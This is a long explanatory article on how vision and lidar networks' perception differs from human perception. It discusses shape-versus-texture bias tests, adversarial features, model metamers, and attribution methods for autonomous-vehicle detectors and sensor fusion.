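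Cruise estimated from its own driving data and simulations that its defect could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. Overall crash rates are better documented. NPR cites Waymo's claim that its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, and adds that two outside analyses support the view that its cars are safer. A low crash rate is good evidence that a car drives safely overall, but a car can achieve it by driving cautiously even if it fails to recognize many things.

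### Detecting a hazard before a person could

Companies sometimes report the opposite, that a car noticed a danger sooner than a human driver would have. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who ran into the road near her school in Santa Monica, California, and she reported minor injuries. According to a Waymo statement quoted by Blad, the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind a stopped vehicle and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo estimated, using a model it describes as peer-reviewed, that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

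The official accounts do not yet confirm this. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it drew on what Waymo had reported and gave no detection time. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), also a preliminary account, confirms the 17 mph and the braking from video, but does not give the speed at impact or when the car detected the girl. If Waymo's two speeds are right, hard braking at 8 m/s² would have taken about 0.6 seconds to slow the car from one to the other, so the car must have detected something at least that long before contact. This would be evidence of a fast reaction, but it would not show that the car detected the girl before a person could have seen her, which Waymo's statement does not claim either.

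None of these investigations documents a hazard that a car detected before an attentive person could have. In the Tempe crash, radar detected the woman more than three seconds before she appeared in the video, but in the police test an officer with ordinary eyesight could see her stand-in from much farther away than the 107 m at which the radar first detected her. The NTSB may be able to make the comparison for Santa Monica, where it has footage from both the car and a school surveillance camera. It would need to publish when the car first detected the girl and compare that with when a driver in the same position could first have seen her.

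## Experiments that compare human and machine perception

Vision scientists show the same picture to people and to a network, record how each labels it, and alter the picture to find out what the answers depend on. Crash investigators, by contrast, can rarely compare what a car and a person perceived in the same scene, and they can't change the scene to see what made the difference. Most of the vision experiments use photographs of everyday objects, because people can judge those without training. Robots often process camera images with similarly designed networks trained on other data, so the results suggest what to look for in a robot but don't establish what it perceives.

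### Objects with the wrong texture

A photograph of a cat shows both the cat's outline and its fur, so a network that labels the photograph correctly could be relying on either. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used a design called cue conflict, making pictures whose outline and surface texture come from different things, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters at every position in an image.

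A technique called style transfer produced the pictures. Let F_ik be the response of filter i at position k in one layer of a network. The responses, position by position, record the layout of the image. The sums

G_ij = Σ_k F_ik · F_jk

record how strongly filters i and j respond together, and adding over all positions k discards where they do so. A program adjusts a picture until its layout resembles that of the cat photograph and its sums resemble those of the elephant skin.

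Geirhos and colleagues started from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, in 16 categories such as bear, bottle and truck. They kept only photographs that all four of their networks classified correctly, and combined them into 1,280 conflict pictures. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern for 200, and then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer. The networks had learned 1,000 finer categories from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, so the researchers translated the networks' answers into the same 16 categories.

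The score, called shape bias, is n_s / (n_s + n_t), where n_s is the number of answers that match the picture's shape and n_t is the number that match its texture. The score excludes all other answers.

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs | 81% |

The last row shows that a network with ResNet-50's design need not prefer texture. That preference works well on ordinary photographs. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's shape, still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every photograph in ImageNet in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. When the small-patch network was trained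 and tested on the repainted photographs, its top-five accuracy was only 10%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them mostly chose shape when tested on the conflict pictures.

### Disputes over the shape score

Researchers still use the test, and some still find a preference for texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports this preference in standard networks, along with a shift towards shape when language guides the training. In *Learning More by Seeing Less* (2025), a smaller network trained on line drawings before colour photographs also chose shape more often. Both results support the conclusion that training affects which cue a network prefers, but there is now doubt about whether the score measures that preference well.

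The sharpest criticism comes from *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 88 people to name the shape in some pictures and the texture in others. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement among participants was 0.73 for the shapes in the conflict pictures but only 0.29 for the textures. People had recognized nearly all the texture photographs in the original study, so style transfer seems to have made the textures harder to identify. Some of the 95.9% may therefore come from pictures in which people could recognize only the shape.

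The shape-bias score also depends on which labels the experimenters allow. When the CNNs could give any of their 1,000 labels, they matched the shape of a conflict picture 4% of the time on average and its texture 21% of the time. When Kim and colleagues counted only the categories in the test, the figures rose to 20% and 30%. Based on these averages, shape matches made up about 16% of all shape and texture matches in the first case and 40% in the second, although the networks and pictures were the same.

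Because the score is a ratio, it doesn't show how well a network recognizes either cue. A network that matches 8% of shapes and 2% of textures scores the same as one that matches 80% and 20%. This matters for robots because their developers often store a network's numbers at lower precision to save memory. As Kim and colleagues reduced the precision of several networks from 32 bits to 2, separate measurements showed that the networks were getting worse at recognizing both shapes and textures, but the score rose as if they were relying more on shape.

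Even the background affects the result. In the conflict pictures, the elephant skin covers the background as well as the cat. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that erasing the texture outside the object raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted photographs did. Altering only the test pictures can therefore change a network's score a great deal.

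Kim and colleagues' replacement test presents each cue alone. It uses ten categories that people recognize by shape, such as clocks, and ten that they recognize by texture, such as brain coral. Each picture scores 1/r, where r is the correct label's position in the network's ranking of all its labels, so a correct label in second place scores a half. Averaging these values gives one score for shape and another for texture. On this test, a standard ResNet-50 showed practically no preference, with a texture share of 0.49 compared with 0.77 on the conflict pictures. Six larger networks from the OpenCLIP and DINOv2 families all preferred shape.

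This is a better measure of whether a network can recognize a cue, but it no longer shows which cue the network follows when two conflict, as they do when a self-driving car encounters a van wrapped in a printed brick pattern. The shape and texture scores also come from different categories, so a network that recognizes clocks easily will appear to favor shape. Kim and colleagues checked the test partly by confirming that training methods expected to increase reliance on shape did so, which is weak support if that expectation is in doubt.

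Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, also avoided conflicts between cues. They suppressed shape, texture or colour in an image and compared how people and networks performed without it. CNNs relied mainly on local shape, such as the outline of a cat's ear, and newer designs and training methods reduced this reliance. Networks for everyday photographs relied most on shape, those for medical images relied most on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture than the other two did. The claim that machines see texture while people see shape was therefore too broad, and the cues a robot relies on have to be measured with its own network and images.

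### Patterns that people cannot see

People can see both cues in a conflict picture, even if they favour one. Networks can also use patterns that people can't see. A change too small for a person to notice can make a network label an image differently, and the altered image is called an adversarial example. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many of these changes exploit patterns that help to predict what a photograph shows.

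Their definition is easiest to state for two categories, written y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any calculation that turns an image x into a number. It is useful if it tends to have the same sign as y, so that the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is *robustly* useful if the average stays positive even after an opponent makes the worst possible small change δ to each image:

average of min y·f(x + δ) > 0, where the size of δ is at most ε.

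A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images but fails this second requirement. The definition depends on human perception only through the choice of ε, which the researchers made small enough that an altered picture still looks the same to a person.

To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only those features could help a network learn to classify normal photographs. They started with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and a network already trained on it. For a photograph x of a dog, they chose a wrong label t, say "frog", and searched for the altered picture x′ that made the trained network most confident in "frog" while staying within a distance ε of the original. They stored x′, which still looked like a dog, under the label "frog". They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the result,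 and tested it on unaltered photographs.

The labels in this training set look like nonsense to a person. Yet when the researchers chose each label t at random, the new network classified about 63% of the ordinary photographs correctly. Guessing would have given 10%, and normal training gave about 95%. In another version, every category had a fixed wrong label, so all dogs were labeled "frog". A network that learned from the visible content would label ordinary dogs as frogs and score close to zero, but this one scored about 44%.

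The result is strong evidence that ordinary photographs contain predictive patterns that people overlook. As with the networks that recognized race in filtered X-rays, the result doesn't show how much a normally trained network relies on these patterns. Not every adversarial example works this way, either. In a published reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool a network, but a new network trained on them learns nothing about ordinary images.

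A robot that uses a pattern of this kind is noticing something that people miss. The camera registers the pattern, and the robot has used it if altering it changes the label and the label changes what the robot does. Such a pattern may be fragile, because a new lens or different image compression could remove it without visibly changing the picture.

### Images that a network cannot tell apart

Metamers reveal the opposite kind of difference, in which a network has discarded something that people find obvious. They were first studied in colour vision. A mixture of red and green light can look identical to pure yellow light because the eye has only three types of colour sensor, and both lights affect each type equally. The two lights are metamers for the human eye, and finding such pairs helped to establish that the eye has three types of sensor.

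Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks. They chose a reference x, such as a photograph of a dog, and a layer l of the network, whose response to x is f_l(x). Starting from random noise x′, they repeatedly changed x′ to reduce

‖f_l(x′) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖,

the distance between the two responses relative to the size of the reference response. The network itself stayed fixed. Every later layer receives its input from layer l, so once the responses matched there, they also matched in all the layers after it. This is the limit set by sensor readings again, applied inside the network.

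Networks are bound to have metamers, which are different inputs that produce almost the same output. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, but one of the last layers of ResNet-50 contains only 2,048. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) give the general rule in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*. If the input has d numbers, and small changes to it can alter the output in r independent directions, then d − r independent directions of change leave the output almost unchanged. ResNet-50 has at least 148,480 such directions. People also ignore many differences between images, so the important question is whether the network ignores the same ones.

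Feather and colleagues tested metamers by asking people to name what they saw, not whether the metamer looked identical to the photograph, because a person can notice a difference and still recognize a dog. They counted a metamer as successful only if the network's responses to it and to the photograph matched far better than its responses to random pairs of images, and the network gave both the same label.

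Twenty-two people viewed metamers from five vision networks, and 21 people viewed metamers from five more that had trained on larger collections. Each person assigned every image to one of 16 categories. People recognized metamers from early layers well, but recognition fell from layer to layer and ended near chance, while the networks still classified the same images as easily as the original photographs. Many late-layer metamers looked like noise. People's wrong answers followed no reliable pattern, so people did not seem to be consistently mistaking the images for some other category.

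An experiment on hearing gave the same result. Twenty listeners heard two-second clips based on speech recordings and tried to identify the middle word from a list of 793. Metamers from late layers of both sound networks resembled noise, and few listeners could identify the words.

A preference for texture doesn't explain the gap. Training on repainted photographs makes networks favour shape, but it didn't make their metamers easier to recognize. A network can therefore become more like people on the cue-conflict test without becoming more like them in what it ignores.

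Adversarial training helped more. It adds adversarial examples to the training data with their correct labels, so that the network learns to resist them. People found metamers from all five vision networks trained this way easier to recognize, though still much harder than photographs. Training with random changes of the same size brought no such benefit. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that resisted attacks best did not have reliably more recognizable metamers (a correlation of 0.31, p = 0.099), so the resistance itself doesn't appear to explain the improvement.

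A network that labels noise "dog" may still handle every photograph of a dog sensibly. Metamers show what its late layers can no longer distinguish, but a search that starts from noise tends to find images that no camera would record. When Feather and colleagues required the images to be smooth, people recognized one ordinary network's metamers more often, so the search method affects how strange the metamers look.

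### Other ways to search

In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) generated a single image to match several networks at once. Their program adjusted the image for each network in turn, ten steps at a time, and cycled through the group thousands of times. If each network discards different information, an image that matches all of them should keep the information they share.

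The idea worked for groups of CNNs. Networks that had taken no part in making the metamers recognized late-layer ones about 42% of the time on average, compared with less than 20% in most of the researchers' earlier attempts. It did not work for a group of transformers, networks that compare all parts of an image with one another. However, the researchers tested recognition with about 25 other networks rather than people, and the "late" layers were only four fifths of the way through each network. The study supports the view that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network, but it can't show how much closer the shared metamers come to human perception.

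Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, reversed the search. A metamer keeps the response of a whole layer fixed and lets the image vary. Their method keeps only one output fixed, such as the network's score for "cup", and looks for the most different image that preserves it. If a_k(x) is the response at an earlier stage k and u(x) is the score for "cup", the program makes

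‖a_k(x) − a_k(x_ref)‖ as large and |u(x) − u(x_ref)| as small as possible.

When stage k was the image itself, the program mostly changed brightness and contrast. When k was a middle layer, it changed texture and colour, and when k was a deep layer, it changed the viewpoint or added more cups. Twenty-five people then tried to classify such images into 12 categories. Images from the adversarially trained network were easier to recognize overall, as with metamers. But they became harder to recognize as k moved deeper, while those from the ordinary network were easiest when k was deep.

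The results don't contradict Feather and colleagues' finding that late-layer metamers are the hardest to recognize, because Feather and colleagues held the deep layer constant, while Tausani and colleagues pushed it away from the reference. Tausani and colleagues also used an image generator that had learned from natural pictures, so their search could not easily end in noise. The two methods sample different parts of the enormous set of images that a network treats alike, and neither shows what a typical one looks like.

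Both methods start with changes the network ignores and test whether people ignore them too, so they can't find differences that a network detects and people miss. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2025) starts with what people can see. A program alters a photograph along directions taken from a network's layers, a person reports whether the change is visible, and each answer determines the size of the next change. People were less sensitive to changes based on early layers than on late ones, and Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network resembles human vision less closely in its early processing. Feather and colleagues found the largest differences in late layers, but their participants had to recognize an object, while those in *MAME* had to spot a change in its appearance.

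### Whether the comparisons are fair

The experiments suggest that people and networks perceive images very differently, but Zhou and Firestone (2019) objected in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people may understand a machine's strange answers better than this implies. They showed people images that look like television static or abstract patterns but that a network confidently labels as objects, and asked which label a machine would choose, rather than what the images were. In eight experiments with five sets of images, people picked the machine's label more often than chance. For example, an abstract pattern with the stripes and colour of a school bus looks somewhat more like a school bus than like a goldfish.

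Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that the agreement between people and machines is weaker than reported and depends heavily on the images and the alternative labels offered. A person can often rule out an implausible label without recognising anything in the picture. This objection doesn't seem to apply to the late-layer metamers, because people choosing among 16 categories did little better than chance and made no consistent errors. But nobody asked them to guess the machine's answer. That is the useful skill for anyone who works with a robot, and Zhou and Firestone's results give some reason to think that people have it for certain kinds of mistake.

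Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, raised the more general problem that performance, which is what a person or machine does in a particular test, may not reflect competence, which is what they know or are able to do. For example, a student who knows the material may fail an exam because the room is dark. Similarly, a person may miss an adversarial change because the eye can't resolve it, while the camera file records it exactly. In the terms used for robots, the eye has not registered the pattern, so the test doesn't show how the brain would have processed it.

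Firestone's remedies are to give machines human limits, give people machine limits, and match the tasks. For instance, one could blur a network's images to the resolution of the human eye. Geirhos and colleagues limited their human participants by showing each picture briefly and following it with noise. This reduced the time the brain had to re-examine the image, which their networks could not do because they processed each image in a single pass. They also matched the tasks by translating the networks' 1,000 labels into the 16 shown on the participants' screen.

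That last step shows how hard it is to compare people and networks fairly. Without it, people would choose from a short list and networks from a long one, but Kim and colleagues' figures suggest that adding it can more than double the networks' shape bias. Neither version is simply correct, so a study should report results with and without the step.

Performance may be all that matters to an engineer deciding whether a car is safe, since competence that the car fails to use doesn't protect a pedestrian. Someone trying to repair the car needs to distinguish performance from competence. If the network could recognize the pedestrian under slightly different conditions, better lighting or another planner may solve the problem, and retraining the network on more pedestrians might achieve little.

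### When no person can judge the input

All of these designs compare a network with people who can look at the same picture or listen to the same recording. Nobody has a natural sense for lidar, radar or the temperature curve of a robot's gripper. Trained people can label objects in a point cloud, but they see it rendered on a screen, and the colours and viewpoint affect what they notice. The rendering might therefore be the reason they disagree with a network.

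Cue-conflict experiments can use people for comparison, but they can measure a network's own preference without them if both cues have a physical definition. A lidar sensor usually records the strength of each echo as well as its position, so an experimenter could give the points of a pedestrian the echo strengths of a metal sign and see which object the network reports. An experimenter could also give the heat-sensing film T-Tac an artificial temperature curve with the peak of copper and the cooling rate of iron to see which property its classifier relies on more. Such a curve may not occur in any real material, however, and a network's response to an impossible input doesn't reliably show how it treats possible ones. Silhouettes and outline drawings have the same drawback as tests of image networks.

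In a lidar version of the experiment on invisible patterns, the sensor's measurement error is a natural substitute for "too small for a person to see". Researchers could shift every point by less than that error, label the scans with the wrong category as Ilyas and colleagues did, and test whether a network trained on them can classify ordinary scans. The network might well succeed, because random errors partly cancel when many points are averaged. If each point has an independent error of 2 cm, the average position of 400 points has an error of only 1 mm, so a network could use differences too small to detect in any single point.

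Metamers depend most on a judge, since someone or something has to decide whether two inputs that the network treats alike are really different. Xu and colleagues met this problem with networks that process graphs, sets of items joined by links, which people can't recognize at a glance. They calculated the similarity S between the original graph and its metamer, on a scale where 1 means identical, and the share M of items whose label stayed the same. Their score is

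S·M + (1 − S)(1 − M).

The score S is high if similar graphs get the same labels or dissimilar graphs get different ones. A metamer with a similarity of 0.2 and no changed labels scores only 0.2, which counts against the network. But S treats every difference as equally important. A lidar network should ignore the exact positions of thousands of leaves, and a score like S would penalize it for doing so.

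A better physical test would measure what matters for the robot's task. For example, researchers could search for a scan that produces the same response in one layer of the network as a scan of a driveway closed by a chain, then measure the widest clear path in it. If a car would fit through, that layer doesn't distinguish an open driveway from a closed one. The search would have to be limited to scans the sensor could physically produce, since a laser pulse can't return from behind a solid wall. Researchers could do this by moving objects in a simulator instead of moving individual points, but the search would then miss any signal that the simulator leaves out.

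Feather and colleagues' search requires calculating how a small change to the input alters the response, which is impossible where radar software deletes every echo below a threshold. Tausani and colleagues' method needs no information about the system except its responses, so it could work with such software or with a manufacturer's sealed system. It would also require a program that generates realistic radar data, like the one Tausani and colleagues used to generate realistic pictures.

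Touch is a partial exception to the lack of human judges. Kamao and colleagues note that researchers have explored metamers for human touch. People could compare two surfaces by hand while a robot does the same. But a gripper that measures heat for ten seconds receives different information from a fingertip sliding over cloth, so Firestone's objection would fully apply.

Using other networks as judges is convenient for any sensor, and there is evidence that it is reasonable for photographs. Feather and colleagues found that people could usually recognize a metamer if other networks could. In Tausani and colleagues' experiment, the accuracy of adversarially trained networks closely followed that of people across image types, but this was true of only some ordinary networks. There are no human results for lidar and radar, so researchers cannot choose suitable networks for those sensors by comparing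 them with people.

A panel of networks can also make the same mistake. If all of them were trained on data in which chains counted as background, they will give the same output for a driveway with a chain as for one without. The match between networks would look like confirmation, and only measuring the driveway itself would reveal the error.

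## Measuring which sensor readings a decision depends on

When a lidar detector labels a rubbish container as a car, an engineer wants to know which of the thousands of points in the scan led to the error. An attribution map gives each part of the input a score that estimates how much the output depended on it. The map usually concerns one decision about one input, whereas metamers and altered pictures show how a network behaves in general. Most maps cover only the detector's output, such as a box labelled "car", and not what the planner did with the box.

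The simplest method is to delete one point, run the detector again and see whether the box changes. This can miss points that matter as a group, as it can with the cells of Thompson's evolved circuit. A nearby car may return hundreds of points, and deleting any one of them hardly affects the detector's output.

### Deleting parts of a scan at random

In *OccAM's Laser*, Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues (2022) deleted random combinations of many lidar points at once to measure how much an object detector's output depended on each point. As far as they knew, this was the first method to score individual points for lidar-based object detectors. It needs only the detector's input and output, so it also works when the detector's internals are secret.

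The method first runs the detector on the full scan and selects one detected object. It then divides the space into a grid of 20 cm cubes and randomly keeps or deletes all the points in each cube. Because neighbouring points disappear together, some runs lose a whole area, such as part of a car's side. The detector processes the remaining points, and the method measures how closely the new output matches the original detection. It repeats this 3,000 times, shifting and rotating the grid at random. A point's score is the average match over the runs that kept it.

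The share of cubes to keep depends on how far away they are. If the detector finds the car in every run, or in none, the runs don't show which points matter. A car 10 m away fills about four times as many cubes as one 50 m away, so the program deletes a larger share of the nearby cubes. At 25 m it keeps 15%, so each cube remains in about 450 of the 3,000 runs.

The match is zero unless a new box overlaps the original one and has the same label. Otherwise it is

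c · (1 − distance) · overlap · (1 − angle)

where c is the detector's confidence in the new box, distance is the gap between the two boxes' centres in metres, overlap compares their sizes on a scale from 0 to 1, and angle is the difference in their headings in radians. Negative factors count as zero. A box with a confidence of 0.8, a centre 20 cm off, an overlap of 0.9 and a heading error of 0.1 radians scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.52.

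Schinagl and colleagues compared several detectors on recordings of street scenes. PointPillars, which groups points into vertical columns, relied heavily on licence plates, which return strong echoes. SECOND, which groups points into small cubes, relied less on plates and more on the thin posts beside the windscreen. PV-RCNN, which processes both cubes and individual points, made the most use of those posts. To detect pedestrians and cyclists, every detector relied most on the head and shoulders. When the researchers retrained PointPillars without echo strengths, it relied more on the edges of the car, much as SECOND did.

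These comparisons use averages over many cars, which are safer to draw conclusions from than single maps. Schinagl and colleagues single out the windscreen posts as a distinctive feature in individual PointPillars maps, yet on average the posts mattered little to that detector.

People easily recognize a car whose license plate is missing or covered in mud. The results suggest that PointPillars may do so less reliably, a difference that looking at a scan would not reveal. An attribution map can't confirm this, but a test with clean and dirty plates would show whether it is true.

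### What an average hides

This example uses invented numbers to show what we can and can't learn from such scores. Suppose a scan contains three groups of points: A from a car's roof, B from its licence plate and C from a hedge behind it. A researcher runs the detector on every combination of these groups and records how well it finds the car.

| Groups kept | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
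|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection score | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The four runs with A average 0.65, and the four without it average 0.05, so A's contribution is 0.60. The same calculation gives 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20 for B and 0.35 − 0.35 = 0 for C.

Schinagl and colleagues average only the runs that keep a point, without subtracting the others. Their formula would give 0.65, 0.45 and 0.35. The order is the same, but the hedge gets 0.35 despite having no effect, because the detector often finds the car in runs that include the hedge. A score in one of their maps therefore has meaning only relative to the scores of other points.

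Even with the subtraction, the values don't show how much of the score depends on A and B being present together. Their contributions of 0.60 and 0.20 add up to the full score of 0.8, but A alone scores 0.5 and B alone 0.1. The remaining 0.2 appears only when both are present, and the averaging gives half of it to each. A second detector might score 0.6 for A alone, 0.2 for B alone and 0.8 for both. It would get the same contributions, although its two cues simply add up. If a van hid the roof, the first detector would score 0.1 and the second 0.2.

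Researchers can calculate the joint effect of each pair of inputs separately, and in real data it can be large. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on the same street recordings. They trained another model to predict which of the two would find an object, based on properties such as its distance, its type and the number of lidar points on it. The average joint effect of distance and number of points was 0.087, larger than the effect of viewing direction alone (0.049). Objects that were distant and also had few lidar points were harder to detect than the two separate effects would suggest.

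These figures describe the prediction model, which was often wrong, and they cover properties of objects rather than individual points. They still show that joint effects are too important to ignore. Listing every joint effect soon becomes impossible, since ten groups of points already form 45 pairs, not counting combinations of three.

### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Researchers with access to a network's internals can calculate its gradient, which is how much the output would change if one reading changed very slightly. This is fast, but it can miss important readings. Suppose a detector is fully confident once a car has returned 50 points. If the car returns 200, a slight change to any one of them makes no difference, so the gradient is zero for every point even though the detector needs 50 of them to be fully confident.

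Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, avoid this by starting from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information. The method moves the input in small steps from the baseline to the actual reading and averages the gradient along the way:

contribution of reading i = (actual value − baseline value) × average gradient for i along the path

The contributions of all the readings add up to the difference between the network's output for the actual input and its output for the baseline.

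The invented detector shows how much the baseline matters. Let a (the roof) and b (the plate) run from 0 when absent to 1 when present. The score is 0.5a + 0.1b + 0.2ab. Starting with both absent, the method gives the roof 0.6 and the plate 0.2, as before. Starting with the roof already present, it gives the roof 0 and the plate 0.3. The detector and the scan are the same in both cases, but with the second baseline the method measures only what the plate adds when the roof is already present.

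For lidar, it isn't obvious what the baseline should be. A black picture is a common choice for a camera, but a lidar point is a position in space, and no position means "nothing here". In *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack*, You, Xu and Demetriou (2026) present Saliency-LiDAR, which starts with all of a car's points gathered at one base point, an arrangement no sensor would record, and slides them to their real positions. They used the nearest corner of a region around the car as the base point, which keeps all 25 steps close to the car. Using the lidar itself would instead move each point along its own beam, as if the surface had been closer.

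You et al. added up the contributions over many scenes on an overhead grid with cells about 10 cm wide. For cars 5 to 8 m ahead, the most important area for PointPillars was the left corner, whereas for SECOND it was an L-shape along the car's edges.

Part of this pattern may come from the sensor. Lidar beams mostly return from a car's surface, so the cells along its edges contain the most points and can collect the highest totals whatever the detector does. The difference between the two detectors is better evidence of what each depends on, because they processed the same kind of scene. It partly agrees with the deletion experiments, where SECOND also depended on edges. The left corner is harder to reconcile with PointPillars' reliance on licence plates, which are usually in the middle of a bumper. A view from above can't resolve this, since it doesn't separate a plate from the bumper around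 it.

### Dividing a prediction between sensors

After a failure, an investigator may first want to know which sensor was responsible. Many cars combine camera, radar and lidar data in one network, whose later layers mix the data so thoroughly that no value there comes from a single sensor. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (Park, Park et al., 2025) presents a way to split such a network's prediction into contributions from each sensor.

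The task would be easy if every layer were linear. A layer that combines camera features x_c and radar features x_r would produce

W_c x_c + W_r x_r + b

where the weights W and the constant b are fixed after training. The three terms are the camera's share, the radar's share and a share that belongs to neither. The next layer could process each share separately, and they would still add up to the correct total.

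Real networks contain nonlinear steps. A common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose the shares are 3 from the camera, −1 from the radar and 0.5 from the constant. Their total is 2.5, which ReLU leaves unchanged. But applying ReLU to each share separately gives 3, 0 and 0.5, which add up to 3.5.

Park and colleagues therefore run the network twice. In the first run, they use all the sensors and store the ratio of output to input at each such step. For ReLU, this ratio is 1 if the total was positive and 0 if it was negative. In the second run, they multiply every share by the stored ratio, so the shares in the example stay at 3, −1 and 0.5 and add up correctly. They also store the scaling factors that some layers calculate from the data. With all these values fixed, the network is linear, and its original prediction is exactly the sum of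 the final shares.

The test used a network that marks vehicles on a map seen from above. It replaced one sensor's input with data from an unrelated moment and compared each sensor's share before and after. The replaced sensor's share should change, giving a correlation near 0, while the other sensor's share should stay the same, giving a correlation of 1.

| Input replaced | Share compared | Correlation without fixed values | Correlation with fixed values |
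|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Radar | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Radar | Camera | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Camera | Camera | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Camera | Radar | 0.22 | 1.00 |

With camera, radar and lidar together, the correlation was again 1.00 for the share of the sensor that kept its data, and between 0.03 and 0.23 for the others.

The method guarantees the perfect scores, because once the ratios are fixed, the radar data no longer enter the calculation of the camera's share and replacing them cannot change it. The scores confirm that the shares are separate, but not that the division reflects how the network would behave with a different input. The low correlations are more informative, because a share could have depended mostly on the stored ratios and barely on its own sensor. The network that combined lidar and camera shows some sign of this, since the camera's share still had a correlation of 0.44 with the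 original after the researchers replaced the camera data.

The third share, which contains no data from any sensor, gives a clearer sign. Park and colleagues found that it still picked out vehicles to some extent. They attribute this mainly to the stored ratios, which preserve a trace of the original scene. As with the extra 0.2 in the invented example, part of the prediction comes from the sensors in combination, and there is no single correct way to divide it between them.

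The stored ratios can also hide one sensor cancelling another's contribution. If the radar's share in the example were −4 instead of −1, the total would be −0.5, which ReLU would turn into 0. The stored ratio would then be 0, and so would both sensors' shares at that step. Without the radar, though, the step would have passed on 3.5. The shares therefore describe the prediction the network made, but don't reliably show what it would do if a sensor failed.

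Park and colleagues report another limit. Networks that use attention multiply features from different sensors together, and the product can't be assigned to either sensor. They also warn that users may trust a clear division between sensors too much, since it doesn't show that the prediction was correct.

### What a missing laser point means

Deleting readings from a recording is easier than shielding a machine from a suspected signal, but a gap in a lidar scan is also informative, since it may mean open sky, glass or a surface too dark to reflect the pulse. When a car drives away, the beams that had been hitting it produce new points on the road or wall behind it, whereas deleting the car's points from the recording leaves a car-shaped hole.

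Detectors can respond to such holes. Schinagl and colleagues deleted all the points inside the boxes around detected objects, and some detections remained. PointPillars also produced detections in boxes that contained no points. The attribution maps showed that distinctive gaps in the ground points caused these detections. A map can mark only the points around a gap, because the gap itself contains no points to score.

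To remove a chain from a scan of a driveway correctly, a researcher would have to replace each point on the chain with the point the beam would have hit on the garage door behind it. A good simulator or a second scan without the chain would supply those points. This takes more work than deleting the chain's points and is practical only for a few suspected objects, not for thousands of random combinations.

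Random deletion also produces scans unlike any in the detector's training data. When one object hides part of another in a real scan, neighbouring points often disappear together, as Schinagl and colleagues argue. That can explain a single missing patch, but no ordinary obstruction removes 85% of the cubes around a car at 25 m and leaves the rest scattered. If the detector misses the car after such a deletion, it may have depended on the deleted points, or it may have failed because the scan was unfamiliar.

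Calculations based on object properties have the same problem. Cao and colleagues explain that, to measure how much the number of lidar points matters for a distant pedestrian, the usual method substitutes values from nearby trucks with hundreds of points, which a pedestrian at 45 m cannot have. They therefore compared objects only with others at similar distances. For objects within 10 m, the most important property was the number of points. From 10 to 30 m it was the type of object, from 30 to 50 m its size, and beyond that distance itself. When all distances were pooled, the number of points ranked first, followed by distance and type, which is misleading for most individual objects.

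An attribution map can be checked without knowing the right answer. Schinagl and colleagues deleted the points inside each box in order of their scores. Compared with random deletion, detections deteriorated faster when the highest-scoring points went first and more slowly when the lowest-scoring ones did, so the map isn't meaningless. But the researchers also used deletion to make the map, so this test can't reveal errors that come from deletion itself.

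Another test checked whether the highest-scoring point lay inside the object's box. It did in 90% of correct detections, and in 97% after the boxes were enlarged by 10% to include features such as side mirrors. This test assumes that the evidence for an object should come from the object. If a detector relied on the hole in the data behind a car, an accurate map would fail the test.

### Maps that barely depend on the network

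A saliency map can look convincing because it outlines the object, even if it reveals little about the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and making the map again. This erases what the network learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change a great deal. For some popular methods, the map barely changed and mainly traced the edges in the picture, much as a simple edge detector would.

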